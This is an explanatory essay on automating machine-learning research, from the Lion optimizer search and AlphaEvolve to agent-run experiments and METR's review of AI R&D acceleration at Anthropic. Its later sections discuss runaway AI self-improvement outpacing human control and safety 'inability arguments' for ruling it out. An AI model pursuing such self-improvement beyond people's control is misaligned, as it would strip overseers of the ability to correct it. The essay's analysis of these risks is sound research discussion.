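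Optimizers that did well on the 20-minute job often did badly on longer ones. As a search went on, its scores on the small job kept rising while its scores on a job about 500 times larger began to fall. In half of 50 runs, the decline began early. The team therefore retested promising programs on jobs 10 and then 100 times larger, and dropped any that failed to beat the baseline.

The program that survived was odd. After software had removed the lines with no effect, people simplified it by hand.

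| In the program the search found | What people did | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Clips each slope and takes its arcsine | Deleted both steps | Quality did not fall |
| Divides a number by the square root of its own square | Replaced this with the number's sign, +1 or −1 | The result is the same |
| Mixes two running averages, with constants of 0.899 and 1.109 | Merged them into one, with a constant of 0.99 | Nearly equivalent |
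| Takes a hyperbolic cosine | Deleted it | The next step overwrites the result |

The merger changed more than it seems to. Rounded to 0.9 and 1.1, the constants multiply to 0.99, but the original ones multiply to 0.997. An average with a constant of 0.99 looks back over about 100 steps, and one with 0.997 over about 330. The finished optimizer, called Lion, is therefore partly a human design. With g as the current slope and m as the running average, it updates each weight w by

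w ← w − η · [sign(0.9m + 0.1g) + λw], then m ← 0.99m + 0.01g,

where η is the learning rate and λ sets the penalty on large weights. If m is 0.2 and g is −3, the sum is 0.18 − 0.30 = −0.12, so its sign is −1 and the weight goes up by η, apart from the penalty. A sum of −12 would move it by exactly the same amount. Lion stores one number for each weight where AdamW stores two, which saves memory. People had designed sign-based optimizers before, but the use of two different constants was new and it mattered. With a single constant, accuracy fell below AdamW's.

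Lion's advantage depended heavily on the task. It raised the ImageNet accuracy of one image Transformer from 75.5 to 77.4 percent, but the gain shrank to 0.7 points with stronger data augmentation, and on ResNet-50 it was 0.1. The image Transformers were trained on batches of 4,096 pictures, the best size for Lion in the team's tests. AdamW did best with 256, so part of the gain probably came from the batch size. On language models of up to 7.5 billion weights, Lion's perplexity was no better than that of Adafactor, a memory-saving relative of Adam. Chen and colleagues reported these results themselves, listed tasks where Lion made no difference, and said that Google used Lion to train the model that predicts clicks on search advertisements.

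Later work has mostly confirmed the weaker results. In 2024 a Harvard team led by Rosie Zhao compared Lion, Adam and several other optimizers on language models and found that all but the simplest performed about equally well. A survey, *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), reports that the abrupt jump between −1 and +1 in Lion's updates can keep some models from converging, and describes a smoother variant meant to fix this. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes another evolutionary search that produced an optimizer with sign-based updates, though the optimizer kept some parts of Adam and the search tested candidates on runs of only 500 steps. Lion is an alternative to AdamW that uses less memory, but it did not replace AdamW.

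### Language models propose the changes

Most trials are wasted when programs are changed at random. Late in a Lion search, about 89 percent of new programs duplicated earlier ones, and 70 percent of the lines in a typical program had no effect. A large language model is trained on a lot of code and research, so the edits it proposes usually make sense. It can also change several lines at once so that they still fit together, which a random change almost never does.

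AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, keeps the evolutionary loop but replaces the random changes with a language model's edits. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the system holds a population of programs, has the model modify some of the better ones, and scores the results with an evaluator that the user normally supplies. The user also writes the instructions and the starting code, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026). The model can write any code, so it isn't limited to a list of allowed operations.

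The human work shifted from deciding what a search could build to defining precisely, in the evaluator, what counted as good. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a paper on how mathematicians and scientists used AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions.

A survey of scientific agents, *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), lists data-centre scheduling, matrix multiplication and circuit design among AlphaEvolve's uses. Google DeepMind reported that a new scheduling rule recovered an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing capacity. A better way of dividing up large matrix multiplications made the routine that performs them 23 percent faster and cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1 percent. The overall saving was much smaller because the routine must have taken up only about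 a twentieth of the training time. Saving 1 percent of a very expensive training run is still worthwhile, and Google said the work took days instead of the months engineers would have needed.

Outsiders cannot check those savings. For the matrix routine, Google used rules written by its own experts as the baseline, which is sensible. On two mathematical problems, Google DeepMind tested a version that always gave the language model the original program instead of the best ones found so far, and it did worse. This suggests that the evolutionary loop helped on those problems, but it does not show that the loop was needed for the gains in training. The published mathematical results do not seem to depend on Google's models or software. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that an open system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published scores on five of nine problems.

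### An agent edits a training script

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, applied a simpler loop directly to machine learning research. In his project, autoresearch, an LLM agent tries to improve the script that trains a small language model of about 50 million weights. The agent reads the best script so far and the record of earlier experiments, then writes a new version. It may change anything in the script, including the architecture, optimizer and hyperparameters. The new script trains the model for exactly five minutes on one GPU, and replaces the old one only if the model scores better on validation text.

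The score is in bits per byte, the average number of bits the model would need to encode each byte of the text, and lower is better. A byte is roughly one letter of English and takes eight bits uncompressed, so a score near 1 means the model predicts the text well enough to compress it about eightfold. Karpathy's agent reached about 0.978 in fewer than 100 trials.

That number alone can't show whether the task needed a language model, so *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared nine methods on the same script. Each had 24 hours of training time on one GPU and ran with three seeds. All began with Karpathy's settings, which score about 0.991.

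Eight of the nine methods could change only 14 settings. A program extracted these settings from the script, and people chose the range for each. The settings included learning rates and batch sizes, but also the number of layers and the attention pattern, so the search covered a little architecture. Four of the eight methods were classical: random search and three methods that learn from earlier trials (TPE, SMAC and CMA-ES). Another three used a language model to choose the settings, and these were two versions of the published method LLAMBO and a restricted form of Karpathy's agent. The eighth, Centaur, was a hybrid. The ninth method, Karpathy's agent in its original form, could rewrite the code.

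| Method | Language model | Best score, mean ± standard deviation | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur (hybrid) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 | 17% |
| Centaur (hybrid) | Qwen3.5, 27 billion weights | 0.9763 ± 0.0005 | 15% |
| TPE | none | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11% |
| Agent editing code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 5% |
| SMAC | none | 0.9778 ± 0.0020 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | none | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 16% |
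| Agent editing code | Qwen3.5, 27 billion weights | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 12% |
| Agent editing code | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9826 ± 0.0004 | 3% |
| LLAMBO, as first published | Qwen3.5, 27 billion weights | 0.9862 ± 0.0041 | 48% |
| Random search | none | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56% |
| LLAMBO, later version | Qwen3.5, 27 billion weights | 0.9882 ± 0.0012 | 61% |
| Agent limited to 14 settings | Qwen3.5, 27 billion weights | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 1% |

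Ferreira and colleagues conclude that classical methods beat language models used alone, even the strongest they tried. Their data support this for the smaller model but not for Opus 4.6 editing code. Opus's average was 0.0002 worse than TPE's, but with three runs of each, the standard error of that difference is about 0.0019, so the two are indistinguishable. Opus's average was also slightly better than those of SMAC and CMA-ES.

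Random search was clearly worse than either. It improved on Karpathy's settings by 0.0037, about a quarter of TPE's gain, and trailed TPE by more than six standard errors. Over half of its trials ran out of memory, but those failed within 30 seconds, so it still completed about 250 full trials, compared with about 280 for TPE. Learning from results therefore mattered more on this task than it had in most of the cell spaces.

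The agent restricted to 14 settings did worst, because it made tiny changes near its starting point and rarely tried anything else. LLAMBO searched too widely, and it ran out of memory about as often as random search even though it had the record of every failed trial. TPE, which builds a statistical model of its results, learned to avoid the settings that failed.

Centaur combines the two approaches. CMA-ES proposes every trial, but on 30 percent of them the language model receives the proposal, the optimizer's internal state and the recent results, and can override the proposal, which it nearly always does. In one trial, CMA-ES suggested a batch of 61 examples and attention over the full text in every layer. The model changed the batch size to 64, which suits the hardware, and switched to short-range attention, which needs less memory. The result was the best of that run so far.

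The hybrid with Opus 4.6 has the best average in the table. It leads TPE by 0.0029, a little over twice the standard error, which suggests a real difference but is too small to be conclusive with three runs. The language model also seems to have contributed less than the hybrid's rank suggests. In the one run that Ferreira and colleagues examined closely, it produced 32 percent of the trials but only 25 percent of the improvements. A Qwen model with just 0.8 billion weights, used on 10 percent of trials, reached 0.9744 over two runs, almost level with Opus. When the 27-billion-weight model controlled 80 percent of the trials, the score fell to 0.9902, barely better than Karpathy's starting point.

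The comparison used one small task, with trials so short that a change that helps only in longer training would look bad. The language models had no tools and couldn't look up papers. The team also left out classical methods that stop bad trials early, so the classical side was not at its strongest either. The time spent running the language models wasn't counted. Several of the researchers, including Frank Hutter, have spent years developing classical tuning methods, though they published their code and their hybrid uses a language model. Code editing improved from 0.9910 with the smallest Qwen model to 0.9770 with Opus 4.6, and Anthropic has released several models since, so a newer one might well beat TPE. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better than the much smaller 27-billion-parameter Qwen.

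By July 2026 a team at Meta had gone further in combining the methods. In *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch*, Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues (2026) put a language model in charge and gave it a Bayesian optimizer as a tool. The agent can accept the tool's proposal, change it, or narrow the search partway through. They report that it did substantially better than Centaur. Without prior knowledge of the problem, it only matched ordinary Bayesian optimization, but it did better than that method when given hints in plain language. If that holds up, the language model mainly contributes knowledge of the problem, while the search itself relies on the statistical method.

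### Ten thousand experiments by agents

An agent that is free to change anything might still spend its time adjusting learning rates. Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, argues that agents do more than this, based on 10,469 experiments that Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro designed over 27 days. The task was to recognise collisions in dashcam videos. The agents mostly chose from six pretrained networks for reading the video, five kinds of network for combining its frames, and a range of training options. These gave 108,000 possible combinations, not counting continuous settings such as the learning rate.

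Li sorted the experiments into groups with the same pair of networks and calculated

η² = variation between the groups' averages / total variation in scores.

The result was 0.94, which Li takes to mean that architecture explains 94 percent of the differences and hyperparameters only 6 percent. But the groups were very unequal in size, and with ten experiments from each, η² fell to 0.50. Most of the effect came from one choice, a pretrained video network called V-JEPA 2, which all of the top 100 experiments used. Among the experiments that used it, the choice of the second network explained only 3.5 percent of the variation. So the agents mainly found the best pretrained network on a list, which is closer to the transfer learning that Thomas recommended than to architecture search.

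The statistic also can't show that the agents searched well, because it measures how much the options differ and could be just as high for options picked at random. Li's check on a second dataset used 31 random experiments, and the choice of networks again explained about 75 percent of the variation.

Comparisons with random search are more informative. The table gives the best average precision so far. Average precision scores, from 0 to 1, how well a model ranks clips of collisions above other clips.

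| Source of the experiments | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents, in the order they ran them | 0.985 | 0.985 |
| The agents' experiments, shuffled | 0.988 | 0.990 |
| New random choices from the menu | 0.965 | 0.975 |

The agents beat the random choices, but they had thousands of earlier results to learn from and the random baseline had none, because Li began the count after the last of several bug fixes. Shuffling the agents' experiments made progress slightly faster, so by this stage the agents' proposals were good on the whole but weren't improving quickly. The scores are also hard to interpret because they are well above 0.9245, which Li gives as the project's best result.

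The bugs may be the most useful finding. For most of the project, the software scored experiments on data that had leaked from the training set or otherwise didn't belong in the test. It also didn't apply the error measures or the methods of combining frames that the agents chose. As people fixed these faults, the best score rose from 0.848 to 0.9245. The agents repaired crashes on the first try in 52 of 64 cases, but they ran thousands of experiments without noticing that some of their instructions had no effect. Li is the sole author and appears to have a connection with Orze, the software that ran the experiments, so an independent replication would help.

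### What conventional search adds to an agent's design

*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* gives a cleaner test because it separates the agent's work from the later search. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the main experiments, first designs and tests up to 160 networks for a task. It then divides the best one into slots and writes several alternatives for each slot. These alternatives form a search space specific to that task, and AmoebaNet's evolutionary method explores it with up to 160 further trials.

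The full system beat the best published result on 11 of 17 tasks, including tasks in sound, medicine and physics. The language model's design alone did so on ten. The model received no description of seven of the tasks, and it identified only one of those seven datasets, a set of chess positions. This makes it less likely that the model was simply reproducing published answers.

The researchers repeated the whole process ten times on six tasks to measure what the conventional search added. All figures are average errors, so lower is better.

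| Task | Agent's design | After the search | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures projected onto a sphere | 47.4% | 45.2% | 0.014 |
| Pictures made of four tiles | 10.3% | 9.1% | 0.042 |
| Results of chess games | 36.6% | 34.6% | 0.005 |
| Hand gestures from muscle signals | 8.1% | 8.2% | 0.633 |
| Flow through porous material | 0.0057 | 0.0066 | 0.839 |
| Identifying languages | 1.6% | 2.1% | 0.862 |

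The p-value is the probability of an improvement at least this consistent if the search had no real effect. Results on three tasks meet the usual threshold of 0.05, but only the chess result meets the stricter one that allows for six tests. The search also had up to twice the total number of trials. In a separate comparison with equal budgets, switching to the search once the language model had stopped improving did better on several tasks than letting the model continue. The last three rows slightly understate the search's performance, since the researchers always reported a network it had changed, even when the agent's original scored better in validation.

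Architecture mattered much more here than it had on CIFAR-10. On the tiled pictures, the language model's first network had an error of 69.6 percent. Improving only its training recipe for 160 trials reduced this to 57.2 percent, while changing the architecture as well reduced it to 11.2 percent. Changing both also beat improving the recipe alone on four of the other five tasks, usually by a smaller margin. The cell spaces of 2018 contained hardly any bad networks, but a first attempt at an unfamiliar task can be very bad.

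Inside the spaces that the language model built, random search did as well as evolution, with each winning on three of the six tasks. The choice of space mattered far more than the choice of search method. Random search reached an error of 11.3 percent on the tiled pictures after 160 trials in the language model's space, compared with 69.1 percent after 1,000 trials in einspace, a general-purpose space that people had designed. The language model designed a new search space for each task, work that Google's researchers had done by hand for NASNet. Weaker models sometimes failed at this. Qwen3.6 designed strong networks but filled some of the slots with defective alternatives, and the search then made its designs worse on five of the six tasks.

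## What the episode shows about automating steps of research

Google automated one step of machine learning research, and the other steps took as long as before. Suppose a step takes up a share f of a project's time, and software does that step s times as fast. The rest of the project still takes 1 − f of the old time and the automated step takes f/s, so the project as a whole speeds up by a factor of

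1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

This argument is known as Amdahl's law. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, made it in 1967 about computers with many processors, where only part of a calculation can be split among the processors.

Suppose a project takes 100 days, ten of which are spent choosing an architecture, so that f is 0.1. Software that chooses ten times as fast saves nine days and speeds up the project by a factor of 1.10. Software that chooses instantly saves only one more day, which raises the factor to 1 / 0.9, or 1.11, the most that faster search can achieve. To double the pace of the project, software would have to take over at least half of the work.

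Ten percent is only an illustration. It may be too high for the applied projects that Thomas described, where choosing an architecture was one of more than 30 tasks, and it is far too low for a researcher whose whole job was inventing image networks. AlphaEvolve's faster matrix routine saved little of Gemini's training time because the routine accounted for only a small share of that time.

### When the formula gives the wrong answer

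The formula holds only if people keep doing the same mix of work. They often don't, and may do more of a step once it takes less effort. An engineer who can design a network with almost no effort might design one for every model of phone instead of one for all of them. Economists often describe such cases with s^f, which allows extra work on the easier step to make up partly for less work on the others. With f at 0.1 and s at 100, the gain is 100^0.1, or about 1.58, and it keeps growing as s grows. The gain from architecture search was probably closer to the lower figure of 1.11, because most developers reused a published network even after searches came to need little compute.

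Programming may be different. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in 2026 that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. In a note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Thomas Kwa argued that under standard economic assumptions the coding agents alone had made individual researchers more than twice as productive. His estimate depends on how well merged code measures research, and a team may write longer programs when code is easier to produce.

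A laboratory can also move to projects that suit the new tool. If design is half the work on a neglected problem, a tool that removes that half doubles the pace, and the problem becomes worth tackling. NVIDIA's Puzzle is an example, since few engineers would have tried to choose a more efficient substitute for each layer of a large language model by hand.

Automation can also replace a shortage of labour with a shortage of computing time. Zoph and Le's first search ran for 21 to 28 days. If an engineer would have spent ten days of a 100-day project designing a similar network, using the search instead would have extended the project to as many as 118 days. The engineer, however, could have worked on something else while the search ran.

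Computing time is already a large part of research at the leading companies. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 percent of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. If agents produced ideas ten times as fast on the same number of chips, most of the ideas would have to wait for computing time, unless the agents also became better at choosing which to test.

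Nobody knows how far better thinking can make up for missing experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in 2025 using changes in the relative price of researchers and computing. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call those findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies give randomly chosen teams more labour or more computing and compare the results. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

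Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, considered this bottleneck and a second one, which is that training a large model from scratch takes months. They concluded that there were possible ways around both, and that a runaway feedback loop could follow. One reason is that better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so the bottlenecks could ease as research speeds up. This works best if the results of small experiments hold for large models, and the architecture searches give some reason to doubt that they will.

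### Five explanations for the modest payoff

Architecture search may have produced such modest gains because it automated a narrow step of research, which can add little to the whole. There are at least four other possible reasons, and they have different implications for LLM agents.

There is strong evidence that architecture search automated only a narrow step of research. People chose the problem, the operations, the layout and the final training, and the search filled in the rest. But this narrowness can't explain why searches did so little better than random sampling at that step. It is also much less true of LLM agents, which can read papers, write programs and fix most of their own crashes.

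The small lead over random search is easier to explain by how similar the designs were. Nearly all the networks in the DARTS space scored about the same on CIFAR-10, so even a perfect search could improve the score only a little. Agents may face the same problem, depending on what they work on. The Transformer is a mature design, and most attempts to modify it have given no clear benefit. On unfamiliar tasks the differences can be huge, as they were for the tiled pictures that Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked on. Unlike Google's controller, an agent that can write any code can also leave a space in which all the designs are about equally good.

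High compute requirements seem the weakest of the five explanations. ENAS and DARTS greatly reduced the compute a search needed in 2018, but the benefits did not grow to match. This evidence is imperfect because the shared weights that reduced ENAS's compute also ranked designs badly. Still, compute requirements explain why few outsiders used the method in 2017 much better than they explain why few wanted it later. For agents, compute matters again whenever an idea has to be tested on a large model.

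Results from small proxy tasks held at full scale in some searches but not in others. The NASNet cell transferred well from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, but AutoAugment's policy was too weak for larger networks, and many of the optimizers in the Lion search did badly on longer jobs. Agents face almost the same difficulty, because testing every idea at full scale takes too much compute. A more capable agent can't get more evidence out of a five-minute training run than the run contains, though it may be better at guessing which results will hold at full scale.

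Finally, the largest advances came from outside these searches, above all from the Transformer, which Google's early search spaces did not include. This is the best explanation for why the searches' gains mattered so little to the field, though it doesn't explain why the gains on their own tasks were so small. An agent told to improve a given training script has much the same limitation. An agent that can choose its own research question might avoid it, if it chooses well.

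Most of what happened therefore seems to have occurred because the designs were similar and the better route was elsewhere. Agents are more likely to run into misleading proxies and badly chosen directions, because skill at writing code doesn't protect against either.

### What an inability argument has to show

An inability argument is a safety argument that a model lacks a capability it would need to cause a given harm. Here the harm is runaway self-improvement, in which each AI system helps build a better one, too fast for people to keep control. In July 2026 Anthropic made this argument about Claude Opus 5. It wrote that the model was not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers, and did not cross the company's threshold for "dramatic" acceleration due to AI.

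By 2017, architecture search software could already optimize a given score in a given space, and no runaway self-improvement followed. Strong performance on such a task therefore doesn't, on its own, show that a new model is dangerous. A developer also can't show that a model is safe by pointing out that it only does this kind of task in tests. Someone has to find out how well it does the parts of research that people still did in 2017: choosing the problem, the space and the measure, and judging whether a result will hold at scale.

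Such a test would give the model a broad aim, like making language models learn from less text, and leave the rest to it. A claim that the model can't do this would be fairly convincing if it kept choosing unimportant problems, chose measures it could satisfy without real progress, or reported gains that vanished in larger models. The claim would be less convincing if people had written the task and decided how to score it, and the model then fell a little short.

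A serious objection to using the precedent at all is that Zoph and Le's controller could only write descriptions of other networks, so we can learn little about general agents from one disappointing result with it. The searches also lacked the feedback that runaway improvement requires, because a better image classifier did not make the next search any better at searching. Even if Google had used the recurrent cell from the Penn Treebank search in the controller itself, a slightly better LSTM would hardly have changed what the controller could find. A language model that helps train a better language model, however, does improve the system that does the next round of research. The 2017 searches therefore did not test the feedback loop that people worry about in 2026, and its absence then is almost no evidence about agents now.

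I.J. Good argued in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines and so cause an "intelligence explosion". His conclusion does not follow, but for a different reason. Cunningham and colleagues point out that even a machine that does all of the research can slow down if each improvement is harder to find than the last. So the episode shows that skill at optimizing scores does not necessarily lead to an intelligence explosion, but it is not evidence that agents cannot cause one.

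The bottleneck formula shows another weakness in inability arguments. Suppose an agent is very bad at choosing problems, which is 10 percent of the work. If people do that part and agents do everything else instantly, research becomes ten times as fast. Someone who argues that agents can't do research alone must therefore also show that the human share is large enough, or slow enough, to prevent a large speedup.

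A developer can look for such acceleration directly, but outsiders usually can't. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, lists the evidence its reviewers had. The public evidence included METR's estimates of how long a software task Claude models could complete. The results of Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs of faster research were in an unpublished document.

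### Agents on open questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, came close to the test that an inability argument needs. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers: how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt, and how to detect when new data no longer resemble the data a model can handle. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in language model credit, additional GPU credit, and access to the open web. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers.

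The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired GPU machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the papers. People stepped in to fix a bug in the agents' software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Most collaborators who answered a survey beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

The reviewers nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible ideas, similar to the researchers' own first approaches, but dropped them after weak tests on small, hand-picked or artificial data. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could help, which the reviewer Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap". Both agents finished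 with more than half of their language-model credit unspent, so a shortage of money does not explain these decisions.

The agents' response to criticism may be more revealing. Another copy of the model reviewed their drafts in about fifteen rounds and never recommended acceptance, but the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of starting again with a better design. The automatic reviewer found many of the faults that human reviewers later raised, though it mixed them with minor complaints. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable automatic reviewer could be used to train better researchers. But both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether this reviewer recognised quality or would have rejected any paper.

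Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question, although the scores were too low for that to fully explain them. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software produced nearly all the same failures. Stronger models have appeared since, and the team plans to test some of them.

Kirgis and colleagues don't know how much progress at the leading companies depends on open-ended research, and this is the hardest limitation to remove. If most of that progress comes from raising scores on well-defined tasks, an agent's poor judgment about research questions would slow it very little.

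### The pace of progress at Anthropic

Agents have become very good at well-defined tasks. According to BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected*, Anthropic asks each model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

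Code that can be made 52 times faster started far from its limit. A company has usually already optimized its real training code, and a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. The 52-fold speedup therefore does not mean that Anthropic's research, or even its real training runs, became 52 times as fast.

Anthropic's test of judgment is closer to what people did in 2017. Models were shown a research session just before a researcher took a wrong turn. Mythos Preview picked a better next step than the researcher had 64 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The improvement is evidence that models' judgment is getting better, but the test includes only moments when the researcher went wrong, so the researcher's choice is unusually easy to beat.

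In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. A model can lead many pieces of work without deciding which are worth doing.

None of these figures measures how fast the company's models are improving. Cunningham and colleagues worked out how strong the feedback from better models to better research would have to be for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in staff or computing. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

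r × e × c > 1.

- r is the percentage growth in algorithmic efficiency for each percent of growth in research effort. They set it at 1, because each had been roughly tripling every year.
- e is the extra research effort that comes from a model one point better on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks.
- c is how strongly capability responds to algorithmic efficiency. They put it at 6.5, which means that doubling the efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

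The condition holds if e is greater than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent per point. To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points since Anthropic launched its coding agent in February 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. They concluded that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself but was getting stronger.

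The conclusion is fragile because the paper also lists an estimate that algorithmic efficiency has grown tenfold a year rather than threefold. That figure would raise r to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7 percent, which is below 9. Other errors work in the opposite direction. The engineers probably exaggerated, and their productivity is only part of research effort, which also includes computing. An average over 16 points can also hide a much larger gain from the last few.

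Cunningham and colleagues also describe how an acceleration could start and then stall, which they call a "growth spurt". If training a model requires two processes and AI reduces the resources needed for only one of them, the total can never fall below what the other requires. This is the bottleneck formula again. They expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as it does when making a model run faster, and less where checking takes many, as it does when improving architectures.

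Anthropic also estimated in a public report in August that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below twofold and it considered a higher figure than twofold plausible. In late September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

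The most detailed outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration.

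The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable ways of analysing the data give factors from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the factor was 1.4. That could mean Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less specialised for benchmarks than other companies' are.

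Part of the change may have little to do with AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, but it confidently ruled out faster growth in training computation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR also cautions, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period, and that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement in everything else.

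Anthropic's staff reported a far larger effect. In informal polls, those with access to its most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. If that figure and METR's factor of two were both right, the bottleneck formula would give

1 / ((1 − f) + f/12) = 2, so f ≈ 0.55.

Nearly half of what sets the company's pace would then be things AI had not sped up, such as waiting for experiments to finish. The comparison is rough, since METR's factor covers a year and the polls cover only the end of it. It is at least as likely that the staff overestimated their gains.

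METR reported no sign of a bottleneck serious enough to prevent further progress. This finding matters most for the argument here, but outsiders can't check it. METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and thezvi notes that this included the analysis of bottlenecks. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would help others go faster.

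McCandlish also wrote that, by METR's account, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. That agrees with what Kirgis and colleagues found, and the architecture searches give reason to look for this kind of inability. Yet if METR is right, the inability didn't prevent the pace from doubling with people in charge and models working mostly as assistants. It may still be good evidence against a runaway without people.

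This makes the second half of Anthropic's July argument, about dramatic acceleration, much harder to defend than the first. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared to have been crossed already. In response to the report, McCandlish said that AI was speeding up research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much", and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.
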